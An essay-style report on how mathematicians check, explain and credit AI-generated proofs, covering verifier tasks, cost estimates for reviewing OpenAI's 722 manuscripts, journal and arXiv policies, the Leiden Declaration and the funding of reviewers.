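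In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles that used the same ideas. The sample is very small, but the result shows that experts can sometimes learn from a machine's solutions without a verbal explanation.

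These players improved by studying moves they already believed were good, not by checking the machines' moves for errors. They then had to play without help, so they kept practising and soon found out whether they had learned anything. A mathematician could study a kernel-checked proof in the same way, but has no regular match to test what they have learned. Partial understanding is also a bigger problem in mathematics. A Go player can copy a strong opening without knowing why it works, but someone who copies a step from a proof into a new setting has to know whether the conditions still hold.

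Checking may not be the best exercise for mathematicians who want to preserve their skill. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student's account of research, Panidapu describes intuition as coming from trying to solve problems and repeatedly failing. Riehl likewise said on Science Friday that failed attempts had taught her which approaches were likely to work on similar problems later. A student who closes an AI proof after the first page and tries to finish it alone gets this kind of practice, and can then compare the attempt with the rest of the proof.

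## The tasks of a human verifier

Someone who reads an AI-written proof may want to find errors, to confirm what the theorem says or to learn from the argument, and each of these calls for different work. Tao breaks the work down by starting from a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and adding a requirement wherever the goal would let through something useless. The result is a sequence of five stages after somebody poses a problem:

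1. Proof generation: a person or an AI system produces a proof.
2. Verification: somebody establishes that it is correct.
3. Exposition: somebody writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Publication: referees and editors accept the result, and other mathematicians digest it and use it.
5. Absorption into the standard theory: textbooks restate the result in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

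AI has mainly sped up the first two stages, so Tao expects "proof indigestion", a backlog of results at each later stage. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one where AI can help least.

Strictly speaking, human verification belongs to the second stage, but a verifier rarely stops there. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies, describes the traditional norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and explain it in talks. An AI-written proof may have no author who can do this, so whoever checks it often inherits the author's work as well. The verifier would then act at every stage except the first, on six kinds of task:

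| Task | Input | Output | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for errors | An informal proof | A list of wrong or missing steps | Knowing where such arguments tend to fail |
| Auditing a statement | A formal statement and the informal theorem | A verdict on whether they match | Reading Lean, and knowing the subject |
| Checking novelty and attribution | A theorem and its references | Corrected credits, and any earlier proof | Knowing the literature |
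| Repairing and simplifying | A proof with gaps or needless complications | A complete or shorter proof | Proving theorems in the field |
| Explaining | A proof the verifier understands | A talk, a survey or a worked example | Teaching and writing |
| Judging what deserves attention | A large number of results | A short list worth other people's time | Knowing what the field needs |

### Accounts by people who have checked AI proofs

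For *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva checked five proofs by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in Banach space theory, which studies spaces, usually infinite-dimensional, whose vectors have lengths. Four of the proofs were essentially correct and needed more work on the writing than on the mathematics. In places the model had credited a theorem to the wrong source, cited a result imprecisely or called a step "immediate" when it still needed an argument. The fifth proof had the right structure, but the model had only sketched some parts and had used terms before defining them. The Acuavivas had to reorganise the proof and work out the missing arguments, and the finished version is about 50 pages long.

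The Acuavivas found that checking proofs was a greater bottleneck than producing them. They chose Banach space theory because they had the expertise to check proofs there. Even so, the model produced two quite different proofs for one problem, and they had fully checked only one when they published. They also chose which of its outputs to develop, so four good proofs out of five is not a measure of its reliability. Their account does show that the tasks are hard to separate in practice, since one reading turned up errors, bad citations and unclear passages together.

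Sometimes the best way to check a proof is to write another one. *Even more on AI and math* discusses an open problem that its author, a computer scientist, posed in 2015. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, recently sent the author a solution of more than seven pages that ChatGPT had found in about an hour. The author worked in the area but could not see the intuition behind the proof or keep all its notation in mind. Both researchers asked ChatGPT to look for mistakes, and it found none. The author eventually decided that proving the theorem again would be easier than understanding the AI's proof, and wrote a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result.

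The new proof makes the theorem safe even if the longer proof contains a mistake that everyone missed. Finding it took so much effort that the author fell behind on other work, and the author doubts it would have been possible without years spent proving related results. ChatGPT had helped by showing what the answer to the problem would be, and it later suggested improvements to the new proof.

The October release gave some specialists many such proofs to check at once. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments on the website Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton writes that he cares a lot about more than a dozen of the problems OpenAI announced. From a quick look, he thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality, and he expected to need months to check and digest the proofs.

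AI proofs also weaken a shortcut that experienced readers use. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* says that mathematicians get a first impression of an argument from its "smell" before checking individual steps. A good sign is a clear account of the main difficulty and how the proof overcomes it, because small errors in such a proof can usually be repaired. AI systems can write "odorless" proofs that look professional but lack this account. A verifier then has to read more of the proof before knowing whether it is promising.

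### Novelty and attention

An AI system may solve a problem that someone solved decades ago, or use another person's idea without credit. AI search tools are good at finding old papers, but their results can distort other tools' searches. Tao helped collect the results of AI literature searches on the website for Erdős's problems. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* recounts that the search tools then began to treat the site's reports as authoritative, which made overlooked papers harder to find.

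A specialist can also recognise how a proof uses earlier work. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, had developed a technique for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. An outsider might have mistaken it for the model's invention or a routine step.

When proving theorems took a lot of effort, the existence of a proof helped readers decide which results deserved attention, because people seldom spent a year on a theorem that nobody would find interesting. Once proofs take little effort, readers need other people's recommendations, and these can be very influential. In November the president of the American Mathematical Society posted on his blog an announcement of a rival, human proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Frank Calegari objected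 in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, that the post implicitly gave the proof the president's official approval. A verifier who recommends a paper because it is interesting should therefore say whether anyone has checked it.

OpenAI has begun recruiting people for some of these tasks. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, the company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for three new results, organising groups of researchers to understand them. The experts also advised on how to release each result.

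### How the work changes as errors become rarer

Suppose 30% of a system's informal proofs are wrong, and a 40-hour reading finds 80% of the errors, as in the earlier examples. Reading 100 proofs then takes 4,000 hours and identifies 24 bad ones, or one for about every 167 hours. At this error rate, verifiers would spend most of their time searching for errors and repairing what they could. Writing a careful explanation of a proof makes little sense before somebody has checked it, and AI can help most by rejecting the worst proofs. Tao suggests that journals could use AI to filter out submissions with inadequate verification, missing credits or incoherent writing, much as they already screen for plagiarism, though he does not think it can replace human referees.

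Now suppose that errors are rare and every paper comes with a machine-checked proof. The kernel has checked the steps, so the verifier audits whether the formal statement matches the paper's theorem. If an audit takes an hour, 100 papers take 100 hours. If 13% of the formal proofs don't state the paper's main theorem, as in OpenAI's release, and audits catch 80% of these mismatches, the verifier finds one about every ten hours. That leaves 3,900 hours for simplifying proofs, explaining them and working out which ones matter. At this level, auditing grows because there are more formal statements to audit, while line-by-line reading shrinks.

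Parts of this change have already happened. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument had some problems, and the corrected version grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version had passed a computer check by 10 November 2026. Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. AI also finds errors without formalizing anything. In a comment under *OpenAI, updated* (2026), Calegari called an AI model's complaint about an example in a paper he had co-written "totally valid", though he said human readers had already found the same error.

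In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) writes that AI tools are good in practice at other verifier tasks, including checking medium-length deductions, finding relevant work in distant fields, translating arguments into formal proofs and reorganising an exposition. Guo warns that the tools also raise plausible but mistaken objections.

At the third level, perhaps one paper in 1,000 has a serious error that the machines missed. Finding one by reading papers in full would take an average of 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Verifiers would therefore read samples, mainly to detect a drop in the system's reliability. One person could read 50 papers a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, that person would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error within the year. At 1%, the chance would be 33%. If the papers came with formal proofs, the same person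 could audit 2,000 statements a year instead.

A verifier needs to know some statistics as well as mathematics, because the sample has to be random. Readers who almost never find an error may stop looking carefully, so somebody might slip in papers with planted errors to test them. Random samples can also miss a rare weakness. Guo cites experiments in which Go programs that play better than any person lost to weak opponents who exploited a blind spot. A verifier would therefore also have to search for unusual cases where the system fails.

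The work of explaining and choosing keeps growing as AI becomes more reliable, because it depends on how many results people want to use, not on how many are wrong. AI may take over much of the explaining as it improves.

### How to spend 1,000 hours on 722 manuscripts

Most fields do not have enough experts to check everything, so verifiers have to choose. Suppose a group of experts has 1,000 hours for OpenAI's October manuscripts. If the 290 results with formal code that the Xena blog counted correspond to 290 manuscripts, 432 have no code. The hours per task and most of the other figures below are assumptions:

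- A full reading takes 40 hours and finds 80% of fatal errors.
- A statement audit takes one hour and finds 80% of mismatches.
- 5% of the manuscripts without code have a fatal error. So do 5% of those whose code does not state the main theorem, which are 13% of the manuscripts with code.
- An undetected error in any of the 20 most important manuscripts without code would waste 20,000 hours of other people's work. An error in any of the other 412 would waste 1,000 hours. The average is about 1,900 hours, and the same average applies to the manuscripts with code.

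The First Proof tests give a rough idea of whether 40 hours is reasonable. The two-day grading session in June took roughly 12 expert hours per answer, assuming the specialists worked eight-hour days. But those problems had short human solutions, and some of OpenAI's manuscripts are far longer.

If the experts divide their time equally, each manuscript gets 83 minutes, which is enough to audit each of the 290 formal statements. An audit saves about 10 hours on average, or about 2,800 hours in total, because it occasionally reveals that a theorem people thought Lean had verified rests on a faulty informal proof. But nobody can check a long informal proof in 83 minutes. Even if the chance of finding an error rose in proportion to the time spent, which overstates what a reader would find in a quick skim, spending 83 minutes on each of the other 432 manuscripts would save only about 1,100 more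 hours.

Another plan is to choose 25 of the 432 manuscripts at random and read them in full. On average, the experts would find one fatal error and save about 1,900 hours. Unlike with the other two plans, they would also learn a little about the manuscripts they had not read. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the 432 were wrong.

The experts could instead start with the results that most others depend on. Reading the 20 most important manuscripts would take 800 hours and save 16,000. The remaining 200 hours would be enough for 200 audits, which would save about 2,000 more hours.

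| Plan | Work done | Expected hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 290 audits and 432 quick skims | 2,800 to 4,000 |
| Random sample | 25 full readings | 1,900 |
| Priority | 20 full readings and 200 audits | 18,000 |

The priority plan does best because a few errors would do most of the damage. It would still save about 10,000 hours even if only half of the manuscripts the experts chose were among the 20 most important. But if every error did the same damage, it would save about 3,500 hours, no more than equal shares would.

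The experts could find the important results by looking at which manuscripts rely on others. One of OpenAI's manuscripts concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof, as Leech and colleagues point out, relies on two other new results in the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three manuscripts independently has a 5% chance of a fatal error, the chance that at least one fails is about 14%, so experts who wanted to rely on the answer would have to read all three.

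Even an important paper may not need a full reading if it has a formal proof. For example, four other manuscripts cite OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which has a formal proof. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so an expert can audit the statement quickly.

Before starting a 40-hour reading, the experts should also ask whether an AI system could formalize the proof. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs to the release as it obtained them. Each new formal proof replaces a long reading with a short audit. If the experts can choose which manuscripts get formalized next, they should choose those at the top of their priority list.

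The calculation counts only the damage that checking prevents. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions, they could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. Experts who were mainly looking for ideas might read different manuscripts, including some with formal proofs. A group with 1,000 hours might also set aside time to read a few randomly chosen manuscripts from each release. It would learn almost nothing about a single release from five readings, but it could combine the results from several releases if the company used the same model for them.

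### Is checking just what is left of proving?

Verifiers may be doing the parts of a mathematician's old job that AI cannot yet do well. Guo proposes that a paper should earn its human author no credit for anything a standard AI tool could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. By that rule, a verifier would get little credit today for routine error checking or finding references, and the list of tasks that earn nothing would grow with every new model. Sauer warns that if mathematicians narrow their focus to what they now regard as human qualities, they will be forced "into a diminishing role". He thinks they should radically expand their idea of what a mathematician does.

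The first-hand accounts support part of this objection. The author who replaced a seven-page AI proof with a two-page one could do so only after years of proving similar theorems. If young mathematicians stop proving theorems because machines do it better, there may eventually be few people who can check, repair or simplify a difficult proof.

Braverman replied to this kind of pessimism in December 2026. Proving a hard theorem used to settle, more or less automatically, whether the work was worthwhile. Now that machines can produce valid proofs in bulk, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions are worth pursuing and what counts as good research. Outsiders may accuse them of moving the goalposts, but Braverman thinks doing so is part of the job. He says "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", though AI can help people explore and evaluate the options and may even propose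 good questions.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that mathematicians will have nothing left to do. An AI system might predict perfectly which theorems they would find interesting, but its prediction would be right only because it matched their judgement. Better models do not undermine the argument, because it does not depend on a weakness in AI.

Braverman's argument, however, supports keeping humans in only one of the six tasks, deciding which theorems are worth having. People could go on doing this even if they no longer searched proofs for errors, checked references or audited formal statements. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to keep mathematicians than to keep them checking proofs.

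People also need to know enough about the options to choose between them. If an AI company selects the results, ranks them and writes the summaries, mathematicians who read nothing else may adopt the company's preferences. Braverman says that a community can be a credible judge only if many of its members actively do mathematics. Some of them would have to read proofs closely, including proofs that nobody suspects of being wrong, to check whether the summaries omit anything they would have cared about.

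## Rules, institutions and pay

Whether mathematicians check proofs depends partly on what journals require and who pays for the checking. Journals had to deal with proofs that no referee could fully check long before AI systems wrote any. The editors of the Annals of Mathematics, which published the Kepler proof in 2005, write on its *Editorial Board* page that they will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check this part in the usual way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against mistakes, for example by writing code that an interested reader can follow or by repeating the calculation. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code and its output online.

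Under the American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017), authors should give enough detail for experts to validate the proof, and independent researchers should be able to examine every relevant calculation.

The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* now include a policy on AI. Every manuscript needs a declaration of AI use, and authors should describe any idea or proof that an AI tool contributed and say where it appears. Only people can be authors, and they take full responsibility for the paper, including its correctness and citations.

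Authors who post to arXiv, the server where mathematicians share papers before peer review, risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked output from a language model, such as invented references or a comment the model left in the text (CERN Courier, 2026). After the suspension, they can post a paper only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, according to The Aperiodical. The rule doesn't catch someone who posts an AI-written proof unread if its references are real.

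### The Leiden Declaration

The broadest set of recommendations is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. A working group of 16 people published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Three of its recommendations to individual mathematicians concern checking:

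- Disclose the use of AI and other software in a separate section of the paper.
- Make reviewing easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.
- Keep responsibility for correctness, which belongs "exclusively" to the human authors even when software produced the argument.

The declaration also suggests that professional organisations might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification or an outside review before submission. It says they should also insist that results still go through peer review, which a press release or blog post cannot replace. These recommendations are based partly on the principle that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that with AI proofs, "we retreat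 behind closed doors" because of commercial interests.

The declaration is voluntary, and it leaves the hardest decision, whether a machine-checked proof also needs a human explanation, to each organisation.

### Explaining a proof or formalizing it

Tao calls the declaration an excellent starting point but proposes a stricter rule. He thinks a result should not be published unless its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified".

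DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one important result and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The company would submit an abstract and send someone who can explain the proof, defend its formal definitions and answer questions from the audience. The Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks, and screens out little more than unintelligible papers and naive proofs of famous theorems. A company that presented a broken proof would damage its reputation, and DeMillo and Lipton consider that risk a useful deterrent.

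The audience's questions matter because a speaker could just repeat an AI's explanation. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) compares people who pass on AI-written explanations to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is certain to win one game or draw both, but has shown no skill. An audience can find out whether the speaker understands the proof by asking what happens if a particular assumption is dropped.

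Riehl, who edits a journal in a field with long and technical papers, was more worried about errors. *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* (Riehl) proposed that mathematicians should not count AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes with a formal version of every definition, theorem and proof. Under this proposal, a proof assistant must accept the formal version, and expert referees must vet both the text and the formal version.

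Lean users debated Riehl's proposal in November 2025, in the online thread *Discussion* (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025). Timothy Chow worried about a double standard, since proofs do not divide neatly into human and AI-generated ones. He had served on a committee that awarded a prize to a proof relying on commercial software. To check it, he needed a paid licence and a crucial file that he could get only by emailing one of the authors. Riehl replied that she was deliberately setting a higher standard for AI. Human authors usually know more than they write down, so they can often supply a missing argument, and their theorems are often true even when the written proof has a mistake.

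Chow also pointed out that if admitting to AI use meant months of work with a proof assistant, many people would lie. Rute had already met a mathematician with a recent doctorate who had got a key idea from a language model and did not want to admit it. Such concealment is a problem for every rule that depends on disclosure. However, formalization has since become much less of a burden. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers mentions that he had formalized a complicated paper with an AI tool by July 2026 without knowing any Lean.

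### A correct theorem that nobody can explain

These rules differ most over a result that is certainly correct but nobody understands. Suppose an AI company publishes a formal proof of an important theorem. Lean's kernel has accepted it, people have audited the formal statement, and anyone can download the code. There is also a long AI-written manuscript that nobody has managed to follow.

Such cases are now plausible. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, it supplied 166 pages of prose and 616,000 lines of Lean. Soon afterwards, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, nobody had yet said publicly that they had read the whole manuscript. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out without a paper.

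| Rule | Would it admit the result? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| American Mathematical Society guidelines | Yes | Experts can inspect the code and rerun the check |
| Leiden Declaration | Possibly | A person must take responsibility, and each organisation decides whether to require a human description |
| Annals of Mathematics statement | Probably not | There is no human part for referees to check |
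| Riehl's norm | Not yet | Referees must also vet the manuscript |
| Tao's talk test | No | Nobody can give the talk |
| DeMillo and Lipton's meeting test | No | The society might accept the abstract, but the speaker could not explain the proof |

The Annals editors could argue that the audited formal statement is the human contribution and that a proof assistant's kernel is a stronger safeguard than any in their policy. But that policy was clearly meant for authors who had done most of the reasoning themselves. Riehl's norm could eventually allow the result to be accepted even if no one can explain it, because referees can follow every line of a manuscript without seeing why the proof works.

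The talk test has the opposite weakness. The flawed 2019 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture would probably have passed it. A journal that wants its papers to be both correct and understood therefore needs something like Riehl's norm as well as Tao's.

Whether the unexplained theorem belongs in the literature depends on what publication is for. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* lists three things that publication used to do together: announce a result, identify who contributed to it and show that they understood it. Someone who wants to rely on the generalized Riemann hypothesis needs a permanent record of the statement and the evidence for it, but not an author who can give a talk about it. Tao's rule would do harm if it stopped people from citing such a theorem. It works better as a rule about which papers journals should accept, provided that unexplained formal proofs can be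 recorded elsewhere.

### Registries and new venues

Palomar, a registry of mathematics verified in Lean, could provide that place. Tao lists it among the new kinds of infrastructure that mathematicians need. An entry can show that Lean has accepted a proof of a particular formal statement, but readers still have to find out whether anyone has audited the statement. A registry would be more useful if it recorded who had.

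ProofForum is for proofs that people have not yet checked. Its founder, the mathematician Marco Trombetti, describes it as a kind of GitHub for proofs, where people can point out gaps, suggest corrections, explain the main idea or eventually certify that a proof appears correct. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) hopes that proofs will gradually gain "collective mathematical confidence", and that a record of failed attempts will save researchers from paying for the same computation twice. Trombetti has submitted AI-written solutions to group theory problems without checking every detail, partly to see what readers will find.

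A new entry on ProofForum is therefore no evidence that the proof is correct, and how much evidence it later provides depends on who reads it. A proof may have no objections because it is correct or because nobody has read it, so the site has to show how many people have checked each part.

*Mathematical Discourse*, also on Tao's list, is a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks. A talk published there is evidence that at least one person can explain the result to other mathematicians, so the journal is the closest existing counterpart to Tao's test. It does not replace the meeting that DeMillo and Lipton want, because viewers of a recording cannot ask their own questions.

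The unexplained theorem could go into Palomar immediately and onto ProofForum to find readers, but it could appear in *Mathematical Discourse* only after somebody had understood it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them as a route to understanding. They said companies often rushed to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work. They added that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. According to Weinreich, 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by late September.

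The medallists proposed no rules for checking proofs, and Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely. But they did point out that the companies need mathematicians to study their proofs. A company cannot make them do this, even if it can prove a theorem without their help.

OpenAI responded by contacting some leading mathematicians, which led to the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence on 21 September. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer, one of its nine members, explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that the group is independent of the AI companies. Its members are unpaid and have accepted no restrictions on what they say in public except confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support.

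OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts two weeks later.

### Mathematicians who disagree with the declarations

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. He is glad it exists and agrees with most of it, but thinks it is too confident in places. He asks readers to imagine an AI system that solves problems by itself, formalizes the solutions and explains them well. A human author would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for, and Gowers does not see why people should reject such results. He also does not much like the journal system, and would welcome its collapse under the volume of AI papers if something better replaced it.

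His thought experiment shows a weakness in the rule that human authors must take responsibility. If a person adds their name to a machine-checked proof they had no part in, the name gives readers no further reason to believe the theorem. Responsibility is more useful when an author can act on it, such as by correcting the references or answering questions.

Gowers is much more worried about the loss of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed all mathematicians and only mathematicians, the literature would survive, but reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect by removing people's motivation to spend years becoming experts. That risk is a reason to train people and reward them for studying proofs, whether or not journals insist on a human author.

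Another critic, the blogger profbachman, doubts in *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration's recommendations can protect credit for human work. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not everything those results depend on. As more AI proofs rely on other AI proofs, the human contributions they ultimately depend on will disappear from the references.

Weinreich goes further than either declaration and argues that mathematicians should not use AI at all. In September a related campaign led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which soon had about 700 members. A general refusal would keep AI-written papers out of members' own work, but companies would still publish proofs, and someone would have to decide which to trust.

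### Who pays for the checking?

Journal referees are mostly volunteers and receive little credit. Weinreich writes that editors often struggle to find even one referee for excellent papers, and that checking a flood of AI-generated papers "sounds boring". DeMillo and Lipton accuse OpenAI of expecting mathematicians to act as unpaid content moderators.

Nine days after OpenAI's release, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the effort will fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. The headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links OpenAI's pledge to the criticism.

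The Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *$15 million! OpenAI and Anthropic ask mathematicians to mark AI's exam papers* (2026) that OpenAI is contributing $5 million and will also supply models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to Claude as well as money. The foundation will manage the grants, which will pay for workshops, conferences and similar activities.

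On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $7,000 per manuscript, or perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. Reading all 722 manuscripts at 40 hours each would take 28,880 hours, so the money would pay readers about $173 an hour. That would be a respectable rate if the money went to individual readers rather than workshops.

However, it would cover only one release. GPT-6 Astra's answers in the October First Proof test cost $3.60 each. Experts need about 12 hours to grade an answer, which at $173 an hour would cost about $2,100, nearly 600 times as much. Spending more also cannot quickly produce more specialists, so paying them to read AI proofs takes them away from other work.

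AI can do some of the reading before a paper reaches a referee. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. A chart in the post shows the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 preprints from before August 2026 and 137 from August and September. The share with a major error, in which a central claim needed reworking, fell from 6% to 1.5%. This is consistent with authors catching more errors themselves, but the 1.5% is only two papers, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

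### Can company-funded reviewers be independent?

Companies that pay for checking may influence the people who judge their results. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped fund First Proof, which tests their models. The project's directors took no pay, but some of the money went to research grants for the referees.

The design of the test reduces this risk because referees do not know which system wrote an answer, so they cannot deliberately favour a sponsor's model. They could still have been too generous to AI systems in general, but in June they failed more than half of the answers.

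Reviews that a company arranges for itself lack this protection. DeMillo and Lipton mention reports that referees now screen selected OpenAI manuscripts in advance. They consider it a flagrant violation of the ethics of peer review if the company picks reviewers who know where a paper comes from and what verdict the company expects. OpenAI has publicly described a different arrangement, in which it recruited shepherds and advisers in October. Their advice is valuable because errors are easier to fix before an announcement. But neither a company nor a journalist should present it as independent peer review, since the company can choose whom to ask and which comments to publish.

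A foundation could make reviewers more independent by choosing them itself, paying them the same whatever they conclude, and publishing their reports. The Simons Foundation already acts as an intermediary between the companies and grant recipients, although it would still depend on the companies for future money. Hairer's group avoids this problem by working without pay. Unpaid work may suit nine prominent professors, but it would be a poor model for thousands of hours of checking because people without secure jobs could seldom afford to take part.

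### Credit for checking and explaining

Tao wants mathematicians to give less prestige to whoever proves a theorem first and more to those who referee and explain it. Gowers thinks that if one person gets an AI system to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works out how the solution works and explains it to others, the second person should receive most of the credit. Trombetti wants ProofForum to record separately who generated a proof, who verified it and who made it understandable.

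Weinreich would let anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as an author become a co-owner of it, even after publication. Journals would have to test each claimant's understanding, which Weinreich admits would take an immense amount of time, since explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. This might be practical for a few important theorems each year, but not for hundreds of manuscripts.

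Academic credit also works better as a reward for explaining proofs than for routine checking. Someone who turns a 50-page AI proof into five clear pages produces something others will read and cite. Auditing 100 formal statements and finding no errors is useful too, but it leaves the auditor with nothing to publish. Journals and companies that want such audits will probably have to pay for them.
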